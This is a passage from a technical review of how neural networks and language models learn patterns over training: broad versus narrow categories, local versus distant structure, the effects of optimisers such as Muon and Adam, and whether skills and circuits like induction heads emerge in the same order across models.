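The features that matter early respond mainly to particular words and word pieces, while the later ones respond to whole grammatical classes. This looks like the pattern of the cautious learner, not the one that over-generalises. But the shares measure only how useful a feature is for choosing a verb form. The model may well have distinguished prepositions from other words long before this feature became useful. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by hand, and note that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret.

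They found a similar pattern across languages in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Early features were often specific to one language, such as a detector for the English word "that", while later ones were more often shared by several. The trend was uneven, however. The overlap between the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens of training, but was clearly higher by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of those Hindi did share involved punctuation and brackets.

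The invented grammar shows broad classes first, while the crosscoders show specific detectors first. Part of the reason is that a language model doesn't have to learn to tell words apart. Each token starts with its own random vector, so "canary" and "robin" are distinct before training. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of the smaller Pythia model existed from the start, which they connect with the tendency of early layers to encode single tokens. The model does have to learn which words to treat alike. In Rumelhart's network, by contrast, all eight items began with nearly the same pattern, and training had to separate them.

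A narrow feature can also serve a broad distinction. Many words that end in "-ans" are plural, so a detector for that ending helps the model choose between "is" and "are". A model could use many such clues to tell singular from plural early on, and develop a general plural feature later. Its predictions and its internal features would then emerge in different orders. Rogers and McClelland's network had a similar mismatch, since it separated plants from animals first but named birds and trees first.

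There is therefore very little direct evidence about natural-language concepts in large models. None of these studies follows a family of concepts such as animal, bird and canary through the training of a language model. The closest result is probably Jian and Manning's finding that predictions diverged between classes of verbs about 50 steps before they diverged between verbs of the same class. The crosscoder studies used ordinary text, but their largest model has only 6.9 billion weights, and they classified features by complexity or grammatical role, not by how broad a category each one covers.

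A more direct test could use the method that Malashin and colleagues applied to images. Researchers could take nouns from WordNet, measure at each checkpoint how well the model separates birds from fish and canaries from robins, and compare the results with random groups of the same sizes. They would have to match the words for frequency, because language models learn frequent words much earlier, and "bird" is far more common than "canary".

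### Kinds and parts

Text has another kind of hierarchy, for which theory predicts nearly the reverse learning order. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues developed the *random hierarchy model*, in which a symbol at the top of a tree stands for the whole text. A randomly chosen rule replaces this symbol with a string of lower-level symbols, and further rules replace each of those until only words remain. Each symbol can be written in several interchangeable ways, just as "the old dog" and "a cat" can both be the subject of a sentence.

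A network that sees only the words has to learn which strings are interchangeable, and it can do so from the contexts they appear in. If "the old dog" and "a cat" both occur before "is sleeping", they probably stand for the same symbol. Once the network treats them alike, it can learn patterns among subjects and verbs, and then among sentences. It learns the local rules first because the broader patterns are built from them.

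The strength of the correlations supports the same conclusion. Suppose each step along the tree halves the correlation between two symbols. Neighbouring words under the same parent are two steps apart, one up and one down, so their correlation is 1/4. Distinguishing a correlation of $\rho$ from zero takes roughly $1/\rho^2$ examples.

| Words in the text | Steps between the most distant words | Correlation | Examples needed |
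|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/16 | 256 |
| 8 | 6 | 1/64 | 4,096 |

The number of examples needed grows as the fourth power of the length, which is fast but slower than exponential. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that when diffusion models learn such grammars, the number needed also grows only as a power of the data's size. Diffusion models for text, like those for images, gradually restore a corrupted input.

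Favero's theory also predicts an abrupt change at some point during generation, and experiments with images and text confirmed it. This supports the assumption that real text is built from parts within parts. But the change occurs while a trained model generates something, so it isn't a learning order.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained a transformer on documents from another artificial grammar, which divided each document into segments, then sentences, then subjects, verbs and objects. The most common words varied between documents, so overall word frequencies were of limited use for predicting the next word. By about step 4,000, the model had learned to give nearly all its probability to words that the grammar allowed next.

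The model took longer to learn the deeper structure. To detect it, Rohweder and colleagues looked for a linear transformation of the model's activity in which the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's tree. This worked well only later in training, when distances in the middle layers recovered about 90 percent of the links in the true trees. The loss also fell sharply twice, and the researchers attribute the first drop to the shallow structure and the second to the deep structure. They measured the shallow structure from the model's output and the deep structure from its internal activity, so the exact gap between the two milestones means little.

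The first milestone is both local and broad. To predict that some verb comes next, a model needs only its approximate position in the sentence, and it can treat all verbs alike. A network can learn broad categories before narrow ones and also local structure before global structure, because the two orders concern different trees. It can learn Rumelhart's tree from the top down, where the lower levels are *kinds* of what is above them, as a canary is a kind of bird. At the same time, it can learn the tree in the random hierarchy model from the bottom up, where the lower levels are *parts* of what is above them, as a subject is part of a sentence.

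The following examples combine the two distinctions.

| | Nearby words are enough | Distant words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad distinction | A noun, not a verb, after "the" | "Are", not "is", after "The teachers near the desk" |
| Narrow distinction | "Kong" after "Hong" | The murderer's name at the end of a detective novel |

Ordering by breadth and ordering by distance both put the noun after "the" first and the murderer last, but they differ on the other two. A model would learn to choose between "is" and "are" across an intervening phrase before it learned specific word pairs if breadth determined the order, and after if distance did.

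In Pythia, distance seems to matter more than breadth. The models' performance on text generated from word pairs peaked somewhere between steps 64 and 256. Bayazit and colleagues found that the billion-weight model learned agreement with irregular plurals by about step 500, but took until about step 2,000 to learn harder cases with intervening words. Ge and colleagues found a similar sequence inside the smaller model. For sentences like the one about the teachers, features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the phrase between subject and verb. However, none of these measurements was designed to compare breadth with distance, and "Hong Kong" is an unusually strong pair.

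The conflict is greatest when a broad category can be recognised only from the whole text. Satire and news are very broad kinds of article, but a single sentence of good satire may look just like news. Weather forecasts are a much narrower kind, and the phrase "sunny spells" is enough to identify one. A model would probably learn to recognise forecasts first, for the same reason that the setting with all three switches up is easier to learn than whether the lamp is on.

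However, Michaelov and colleagues found a very early link between predictions and the meaning of the preceding words, which suggests that models don't always start using distant words late in training. An article about medicine contains many clues to its topic, and each helps by itself. If 100 words each explain 1 percent of the variation in topic and are otherwise independent, together they explain about half. A model can add up such clues without working out any sentence structure, whereas with data from the random hierarchy model it has to combine the words at each level before it can use the next level.

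## When the order weakens or reverses

Breadth, distance and strength can each favour a different learning order in the same data. The order also depends on how training turns errors into weight changes, so it can change even when the data stay the same. The theory of modes assumes plain gradient descent from very small weights, but most large models meet neither assumption.

### An optimiser that treats all modes alike

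An *optimiser* is the rule that converts gradients into changes in the weights. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an optimiser that works on whole tables of weights. The gradient for such a table is itself a table, so it has a singular value decomposition. Muon keeps the patterns in the gradient but sets all their strengths to one:

$$\sum_\alpha g_\alpha\, p_\alpha q_\alpha^{T} \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_\alpha p_\alpha q_\alpha^{T}$$

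Gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the patterns with the largest $g_\alpha$. Muon moves them equally far along every pattern, which often makes training faster. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) list DeepSeek-V4 and NanoChat as language models trained with Muon, and argue that the extra speed comes with a loss of the simplicity bias.

They analyse an idealised Muon, which calculates the decomposition exactly and ignores earlier gradients. (The real one approximates the decomposition and averages over recent steps.) Let $c$ and $d$ again be the strengths of a mode in the two layers of a linear network. Both now grow at a constant speed until their product reaches the singular value $s$:

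$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{dd}{dt} = 1 \quad\text{while } cd < s$$

With Muon, $c = d = t$ from a tiny start, so the strength of the whole mode is $t^2$ and the mode finishes learning at $t = \sqrt{s}$. With gradient descent, the learning time is proportional to $1/s$. A mode four times as strong as another therefore takes a quarter of the time with gradient descent but twice the time with Muon.

In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, Muon's learning times for "living thing", "animal or plant" and the species modes are in the ratio 1.63 to 1.32 to 1. For gradient descent, the ratio is about 0.38 to 0.58 to 1. Muon strengthens all the modes together, and the species modes finish first because they need to grow the least. The table compares the canary's scores partway through training, at 1.5τ for gradient descent and, for Muon, when the species modes finish.

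| Property of the canary | Correct score | Gradient descent | Idealised Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Move | 1 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Fly | 1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Swim | 0 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

With Muon, the network scores higher on the fact specific to canaries than on the facts about animals and living things. The salmon's score for flying falls to −0.26 and then returns to 0, instead of rising by mistake. In the hidden layer, the canary stays equally far from the salmon and the oak until the network finishes learning the species modes, so the early split between animals and plants disappears.

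The reversal depends on measuring each mode against its own final strength. If the threshold were a fixed strength of 0.5, all four modes would reach it at the same moment.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, describe the same reversal once the weights have lined up with the modes, which happened early in their experiments when the initial weights were small. They also note that Muon's steps do not shrink as the error shrinks, so a mode that has reached its target keeps overshooting it until the learning rate falls.

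Even when the weights for all patterns grow at the same rate, weak patterns aren't always learned first. Dragutinović and colleagues also studied a simplified form of attention, in which gradient descent learns one head at a time and idealised Muon learns all the heads together. With Muon, a direction in which the inputs vary more still finishes first because it needs smaller weights. A direction with eight times the variance of another takes half as long to learn with Muon, and about a sixty-fourth as long with gradient descent from equal starting weights.

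### A digit and a pixel

To test these ideas on a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added a *shortcut* to the MNIST digits. A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the mark a particular scanner leaves on medical images. Here it was one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit. The researchers then tested a small convolutional network on images where the digit and the pixel belonged to different classes, to see which one determined the network's answer.

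With gradient descent, the network relied on the digit alone for much of training, and the digit still had more influence at the end. With Muon, the pixel began to affect the answers earlier and ended up with more influence than the digit. With either optimiser, a linear classifier could recover both clues from the last hidden layer throughout training, so both networks encoded the two clues but weighted them differently.

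The pixel is the simpler clue by most definitions, since a network only has to check one input. Gradient descent nevertheless favoured the digit, presumably because a digit covers many pixels, which makes it the stronger pattern. When the researchers made the extra pixel brighter, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel instead, and the network trained with Muon now did better on pictures that contained only the digit. The same happened when the pixel was present in only 90 or 95 percent of the training pictures. Learning strong patterns first therefore protects a network against a weak shortcut but makes a strong shortcut more harmful.

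### Finding what tasks have in common

A broad pattern can also be a rule that several tasks share. In another of their experiments, a network received a number from 1 to 4 from any of seven sources, each with its own code, and gave its result through any of seven outputs. The correct result depended only on the number. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. When trained with gradient descent, the network also gave correct results for the other 35. When trained with idealised Muon, it fitted the 14 equally well but did poorly on the rest.

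All 14 combinations strengthen a shared solution, so it grows faster under gradient descent than separate solutions for each combination. Muon removes this advantage by making the strengths equal. The hidden layer trained with gradient descent had about four important modes, as many as the task required, while the one trained with idealised Muon had many more.

The researchers found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on steps of −2. With gradient descent, it handled steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, but with Muon it did badly. However, gradient descent lost its advantage when the researchers switched to the usual loss for language models, added layer normalisation (which rescales the activity between layers), or added ordinary layers after attention. Nearly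 all language models have these features, so the result is weak evidence about how Muon affects them.

### Small batches bring the order back

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, responded that the theory of Muon leaves out gradient noise, an important part of normal training. This noise arises because each gradient is usually calculated from a small batch of examples. On average, it doesn't change the direction of a gradient descent step, but it does affect Muon's steps.

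For a single mode, idealised Muon takes a step of +1 if the mode is too weak and −1 if it is too strong. Suppose two modes still have errors of 2.65 and 1, and the gradient noise has a standard deviation of 10. The noisy gradient has the right sign about 60 percent of the time for the first mode and 54 percent for the second. Steps in the wrong direction cancel most of those in the right direction, so the average steps are 0.21 and 0.08, compared with 1 for both modes without noise. Heavy noise makes Muon's average step roughly proportional to the error, as in gradient descent.

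Jacobs and Burkholz show that, with enough noise and a suitably rescaled clock, the strength $a$ of a mode in a two-layer linear network follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{a}\,(s-a)$$

The learning time is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so the times in the four-item example have a ratio of 0.61 to 0.76 to 1. The network still learns the "living thing" mode first, but the learning times are closer together than with gradient descent. The theory predicts wider gaps in deeper networks.

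The effect was stronger in their experiment than in the theory. They trained a two-layer linear network on a target with five modes, using 2,000 examples. Muon learned the modes together when each step used all the examples, but one after another when each step used a single example. The researchers suggest that the theory underestimates the effect because it assumes the noise is equal in all directions, which is not true of real batches.

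However, small batches do not always lead idealised Muon to the shared solution. In the task with seven sources and outputs, it failed to find that solution even with just 14 examples per batch. Any effect of this kind may be weak in large language models, which use much larger batches.

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a language model with 162 million weights and measured the *effective rank* of its weight tables, which is roughly the number of modes that matter in each. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6 percent, from 42,928 to 43,182, or by 0.3 percent when they also increased the learning rate. In an image classifier, the effective rank of the tables that control attention rose much more, by about 42 percent over the range of batch sizes. Both models were trained on a fixed amount of data, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps, which could account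 for some of the difference. The measurements come from the end of training, so they don't directly show the order in which the models learned.

### Adam, and an optimiser that puts weak features ahead

Adam has long been the default optimiser for deep networks. It rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the extreme case, called *sign descent*, every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only whether it moves up or down.

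Sign descent's effect on strong and weak modes depends on how they are spread over the weights. If each mode has its own weights, sign descent moves all the modes equally and is identical to idealised Muon. But if the four-item network has no hidden layer and starts with all its weights at zero, every non-zero entry in its gradient has the same size. Sign descent then moves the weights in the same direction as gradient descent. The step moves the "living thing", "animal or plant" and species modes in the proportions 2.65 to 1.73 to 1, whereas Muon would move them equally.

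Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, studied networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. They found that sign descent escapes saddles more easily than gradient descent, which would shorten the plateaus between one pattern and the next. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with Adam could also do worse than those trained with gradient descent on the digits with an added pixel, and they failed to count in steps of −2. In other studies cited by Rhee and colleagues, Adam and gradient descent both learned rare classes slowly, while Muon learned them faster.

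Adam therefore seems to fall between the two, and its position depends on the task. It is unlikely to eliminate the order. Adam has long been the default, so researchers presumably found the progression from word frequencies to word pairs mostly in models trained with it or a variant.

Sharpness-aware minimisation reverses the order more completely. Before each step, this method shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, then uses the gradient from there. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) reports that with this method, weaker features can dominate the network early in training and stronger ones later. With idealised Muon, by contrast, a weak mode may finish first but is never stronger than a strong one.

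### Larger initial weights

With gradient descent, the size of the initial weights determines how far apart in time the network learns the modes. The table shows when each mode of the four-item example reaches half its final strength, calculated from the earlier formula and assuming all modes start equally strong.

| Starting strength | Living thing | Animal or plant | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
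| 0.0001 | 1.92τ | 2.82τ | 4.61τ |
| 0.01 | 1.05τ | 1.49τ | 2.30τ |
| 0.1 | 0.61τ | 0.81τ | 1.10τ |
| 0.3 | 0.39τ | 0.45τ | 0.42τ |

In the last row, the modes reach half of their final strength at almost the same time, with "animal or plant" last. The species modes in that row start at 30 percent of their final strength, so they need to grow only a little more to reach half. The formula also assumes that the initial weights are aligned with the modes, which is unlikely if the weights are large and random.

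When a network is very wide and its weights are large enough, it can fit the data while each weight barely changes. Researchers call this the *lazy* regime. For a two-layer linear network, the products $W_2W_2^T$ and $W_1^TW_1$ then stay close to a constant $\kappa$ times the identity matrix. If $E = \Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1$ is the part of the table that the network has yet to learn, the learning equations give

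$$\tau\frac{dE}{dt} \approx -2\kappa E$$

The remaining gap in every mode therefore shrinks at the same relative rate, as in the network with no hidden layer. Here the four items show no coarse-to-fine order, although the data are the same as before.

If the inputs overlap, as photographs do, a lazy network's fixed kernel still sets a learning order, which depends on how similar the inputs look. Shared properties or labels no longer speed up learning. For example, if whales and horses shared many properties but looked different in photographs, a network with small initial weights could use those properties to group them early, but a lazy network could not.

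### Rare groups and conspicuous details

Giving the details larger values also brings the modes' learning times closer together, but does not reverse their order. If the entries for flying, swimming, bark and petals are 10 instead of 1, the singular values of the modes become √106, √102 and √100, so the species modes take only about 3 percent longer to learn than "living thing". They cannot be learned before it because, unlike in the earlier reversal, related species do not have opposite values.

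Unequal frequencies can reverse the order. Suppose each animal appears $k$ times in every sweep and each plant once. When the weights start tiny, each mode's early growth depends on its singular value in the weighted table. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon has a singular value of $k$. If $k$ is 2, this equals the singular value of the mode that carries most of what the plants have in common. If $k$ is 3, the two values are 3 and 2.03, so the network begins to tell the two animals apart before it learns much about plants in general.

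Whether learning is coarse-to-fine again depends on the criterion. Even with $k = 3$, the hidden layer separates animals from plants first, because the animals' representations start to move while the plants' are still close to zero. At this stage, nearly all the scores for the plants are too low. Similarly, an image classifier trained on many dogs and few tools might distinguish several breeds before it learns what tools have in common, even though its representations already separate dogs from tools.

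Losing the usual order can also help here. Muon does not delay the learning of rare patterns, and Dragutinović and colleagues cite an experiment in which it learned biographical facts of unequal frequency more evenly than Adam did.

### N-grams under Muon

No published study seems to measure the n-gram order in a language model trained with Muon. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* that Muon can train a one-layer transformer to predict tokens, but they set the order themselves. They first train the table that links single tokens to their successors, then freeze it and train attention. The successors are also equally common in the first phase, so the model has no differences in frequency to learn.

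The early stages may well still occur in practice, because engineers often use Muon for only some of a model's weights. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) describes a small language model in which Muon trained the weight matrices in the attention and feedforward layers, while Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer. The embeddings and output layer are enough to learn word frequencies and many word pairs. Muon might still change the order in which the model learns longer word sequences, or shorten the earlier stages by making attention useful sooner.

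Researchers could test whether the choice of optimizer affects coarse-to-fine learning by training one model with Adam and another with Muon, using the same text in the same order and the same batch size. They could then test checkpoints from both models on the kind of nonsense text that Belrose and colleagues used with Pythia. The comparison would be worth repeating with smaller batches.

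## Whether skills and circuits appear in the same order across models

People use language models for tasks such as translating a word, answering a question about a passage or doing a sum. Each of these skills draws on many statistics at once, not just on word pairs. The optimiser, the starting weights and the data can all change the order in which a model learns, so models from different laboratories might well learn these skills in different orders.

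In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that skills appear in a similar order in different models, and that a skill that combines simpler ones appears no earlier than its components. They call this the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*.

### Ninety-one small tasks

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, which chain simple operations together.

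| Task | Type | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Simple | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Form the gerund | Simple | run | running |
| Three-step arithmetic | Simple | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |
| Form the gerund, then capitalise | Composite | run | RUNNING |
| Translate from Spanish, then reverse | Composite | hola | olleh |

"Simple" here means only that the researchers did not build the task from others on the list, since three-step arithmetic plainly has parts.

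The researchers tested models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on different mixtures of text, one of which included a lot of computer code. The researchers took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion for Pythia. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80 percent in the main comparison. Tasks whose accuracy never passed the threshold were tied for last.

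For each pair of models, they calculated the *rank correlation* between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean over 45 pairs was 0.81, with a range from 0.64 to 0.93. (The text describes nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and the table of results includes an extra Pythia model.) Without ties, the rank correlation of $n$ tasks is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

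where $d$ is the difference between a task's places in the two orders. With 91 tasks, a correlation of 0.81 means a typical difference of about 16 places, compared with 37 for unrelated orders. A task in 40th place in one model might therefore be 24th or 56th in another. That is close enough to tell early skills from late ones, but not to rank neighbours.

Copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came first. Changing the case of letters came next, then plurals and gerunds, then translation. Multistep arithmetic was among the late tasks.

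### Do components come first?

A composite task emerged no earlier than any of its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in 3. If each composite had two components and the order were random, without ties, we would expect about 25 cases of each kind. The 54 cases are clearly more than chance would predict, although they include ties, which are likely with checkpoints tens of billions of tokens apart.

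Some of this order results from the accuracy threshold for passing a task. Suppose a model passes two simple tasks, forming gerunds and capitalising words, with 85 percent accuracy on each. If its errors on the two steps are independent, it gets only 72 percent of the composite task right, so it fails that task even if combining the steps adds no errors.

The three strongest exceptions all involved giving a first letter. The simple version asks for the first letter of a sentence, whereas some composite versions ask for the first letter of a translated word. A model can often guess the answer to these composite tasks without translating anything, because words like "hospital" and "hôpital" begin with the same letter.

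### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends heavily on how the researchers define emergence. They repeated the comparison for nine models with other criteria.

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80 percent at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
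| 80 percent of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The models agree only loosely on the order when each is measured against its own best, since a correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a typical difference of 26 places.

Liu and colleagues reply that a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being able to do the task. This is a fair objection, because several of their tests have only 20 questions. On those tests, a model whose best score is 5 percent has never answered more than one question correctly, so its first lucky guess counts as emergence. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold marks when the necessary computation starts to work.

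But fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, because they mix up when a model learns a task with how well it ever learns it. For example, a model's accuracy on two tasks might rise from zero toward ceilings of 95 and 82 percent, closing 63 percent of the remaining gap on each every 100 billion tokens. The model would pass 80 percent accuracy after 185 billion tokens on the first task and 371 billion on the second, even though it would reach 80 percent of its best score on both after 161 billion.

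Tasks that models never learn raise the correlation further. For a later analysis, the researchers dropped 12 of the 38 composites because their accuracy hardly changed during training. Most of these require spelling a word backwards. If two models both fail at the 12 dropped tasks and learn the remaining 79 tasks in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still 0.34. With 30 shared failures, it is 0.69. So part of the 0.81 may come from models failing at the same tasks, rather than from learning the others in a similar order.

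The true agreement in timing therefore probably lies between the two sets of figures. A better test would use relative thresholds and include only tasks that both models eventually do well. The training data might affect the result. With the threshold at half of each model's best score, the three Pythia models, which learned from the same text, had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with one another. The lowest correlation, 0.09, was between a Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2. However, the correlations among the three OLMo-2 models were only 0.43 to 0.58.

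### Reconstructing a learning curve from internal activity

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that a model handles in a similar way internally have similar learning curves. They gave the model prompts with a few worked examples of a task, and averaged its internal activity at the point where it was about to answer. The result is a *function vector*, a list of numbers that represents the task. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at every checkpoint as a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies:

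$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\,a_j(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at time $t$, and the weights $w_j$ depend only on the similarities between function vectors. If the vector for "translate into Spanish and capitalise" is close to the one for "translate into French and capitalise", the predicted accuracy curve for the Spanish task will largely follow the measured curve for the French task.

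Over the 26 composites, the mean $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, and the mean error from 7 to 20 percentage points. $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high when the prediction has the right shape but the wrong height. For example, a prediction that rises from 10 to 30 percent while the real curve rises from 20 to 90 can have a perfect $R^2$. When the researchers allowed only simple tasks in the sum, $R^2$ for the largest OLMo-2 model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the mean error rose from 10 to 24 points. The error grew for every model, by 13.5 points on average, so much of the predictions' accuracy depends on including other composites.

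It would help to compare these predictions with the plain average of the other composites' curves, because most learning curves rise, and two rising curves tend to correlate even when the tasks are unrelated.

The method also needs the measured curves of the other tasks in the same model over the same period, and a function vector for the task in question. The researchers calculated that vector only from prompts the model answered correctly, so the method requires a model that can already do the task at least some of the time. It fills in a missing curve after the fact and does not forecast when a skill will appear.

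### Grammar

Studies of grammar can measure the order more finely, because they use many test sentences and more frequent checkpoints. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair matches a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

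At each checkpoint, the researchers measured each model's accuracy on the 67 sets and correlated these accuracies between models. Because models learn at different speeds, the researchers compared architectures at points where the models predicted text equally well. A small and a very small GPT-2 model had correlations above 0.9 throughout training. Correlations were also high among four very small models with different starting weights. Training on subtitles or news articles instead of books and Wikipedia lowered the correlation mainly early in training.

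Choshen and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The very small model was most similar to a given checkpoint of the larger one when their average accuracies were about equal, and became less similar once it had overtaken that checkpoint. They conclude that learning follows roughly one dimension, so a model's overall performance predicts fairly well which parts of grammar it has learned. These are correlations between scores rather than between emergence times, but they don't depend on any threshold.

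The models share an order, but it isn't simply a property of the test sentences. The very small model and the 5-gram models did not have similar strengths and weaknesses, even when their average accuracy was equal. Sentence length and the depth of grammatical structure also did not predict well which sets a model would do poorly on.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models on the same Wikipedia text from different random seeds and tested them every 100 steps. Of 96 tests, 64 ended above chance in all the models. The researchers counted a skill as learned when accuracy reached 90 percent of its final value, and the orders in which the 48 models learned the skills had an average correlation of 0.74. This kind of relative threshold greatly lowered agreement in the implicit curriculum study, but it seems to lower it less when the models share an architecture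 and a training set and the comparison leaves out skills they never learned.

However, the skills developed at the same time, at different speeds. In the early, middle and late groups alike, 95 percent of tests were already improving within the first 300 steps. A list of emergence times hides this overlap and makes the skills look as if they were learned one after another.

Evanson and colleagues also compared the models with 54 children on three skills: simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. The children and 46 of the 48 models learned them in that order. But the models had the same training text and generally agree with one another, so this is closer to one match with a one-in-six chance of happening by luck than to 46 independent matches. On relative clauses, the models did no better than chance when the noun next to the verb differed in number from the subject, which suggests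 that they were matching the verb to the nearest noun. The researchers add that simple sentences are more common and less complex than nested ones, so they can't tell from their experiment which of the two accounts for the order.

### The same model with different seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained more Pythia models for *PolyPythias*, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting weights and the order and packing of the text. Scores began to improve at around step 1,000 in all sizes. Simple classifiers that extract grammar, topic and other information from the models' internal activity also began to improve then, and most levelled off by about step 10,000. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in the loss.

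Individual answers varied much more than average scores. The researchers measured agreement between runs with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of identical answers and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. On questions with four equally popular options, this means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to answer better than chance. At that stage, models still predict largely from word frequencies, which leave little room for disagreement.

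A stable order of skills is therefore compatible with a lot of variation in what a particular model gets right, and with large shifts in timing. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, gave models with 254 million weights a head start by training them on formal logic before ordinary text. They tested these models on the simple tasks from the implicit curriculum study and kept the 17 on which at least one of the models reached 80 percent accuracy. With a head start, average accuracy on these tasks reached 80 percent after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than in a model that started from random weights. Grammar scores hardly changed. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the result suggests a head start can speed up some skills far more than others.

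### Parts of a circuit

A *circuit* is a group of components inside a network that together carry out a computation. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the best-known example in language models, the induction head, down into five computations. In a text that mentions "Ada Brask" and later "Ada" again, they work as follows:

1. At "Brask", an attention head in the first layer looks back one token.
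2. It copies "Ada" into the representation of "Brask".
3. When "Ada" occurs again, a head in the second layer reads the relevant parts of the representations.
4. It matches the current "Ada" with the copy stored at "Brask".
5. It copies "Brask" to the output.

The first two make up a *previous-token head*, and the other three make up the induction head itself. The paper groups the five into three subcircuits and attributes the sudden drop in loss to their interaction, since each is of little use until the others work.

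*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads formed within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. They also changed the attention mechanism to supply information from the previous token automatically. One-layer models, which otherwise never learn to use earlier text as induction heads do, then learned to do so, and deeper models learned it sooner. This is better evidence that the skill depends on previous-token information than the order in which the two appear, because the researchers supplied that information and the skill came earlier.

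The order in which the heads form is harder to establish. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models with about a billion active weights each. One of them, OLMo, had at least three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens but reached the milestone for previous-token heads, which required 30 of them, only at 117 billion. An induction head may need only one previous-token head, so the previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on may still have formed first. The other two models reached both milestones at the same checkpoint.

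The heads that make up the induction circuit also change during training. On average, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final circuit were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first available checkpoint had almost completely lost that function by the end of training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and Yu, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Abilities and the kinds of component that support them emerged at similar token counts in all sizes, and the overall algorithm stayed the same even when different heads took over parts of it. The order in which functions appear recurs across models, but a function can't be expected to stay in the same head from one checkpoint to another.

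The parts of a circuit for German text formed early in training but became connected only later. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied this circuit in one of the smallest Pythia models, with 70 million weights. One part is a neuron that is active on German text, a kind of language neuron that Wes Gurnee and colleagues had discovered earlier. The other part is a set of neurons that continue common German three-token sequences and, in the finished model, depend on the German neuron. Both parts formed at around the tenth checkpoint, probably within the first thousand steps. At that point, switching off the German neuron barely affected the three-token predictions, but the dependence grew gradually over the rest of training.

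The researchers chose sequences that depended strongly on the German neuron. If they judged that dependence from the finished model, their choice could exaggerate the growth. But the neuron's effect on German text in general also grew. Switching it off raised the loss by 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20 and by over 10 percent at checkpoint 100.

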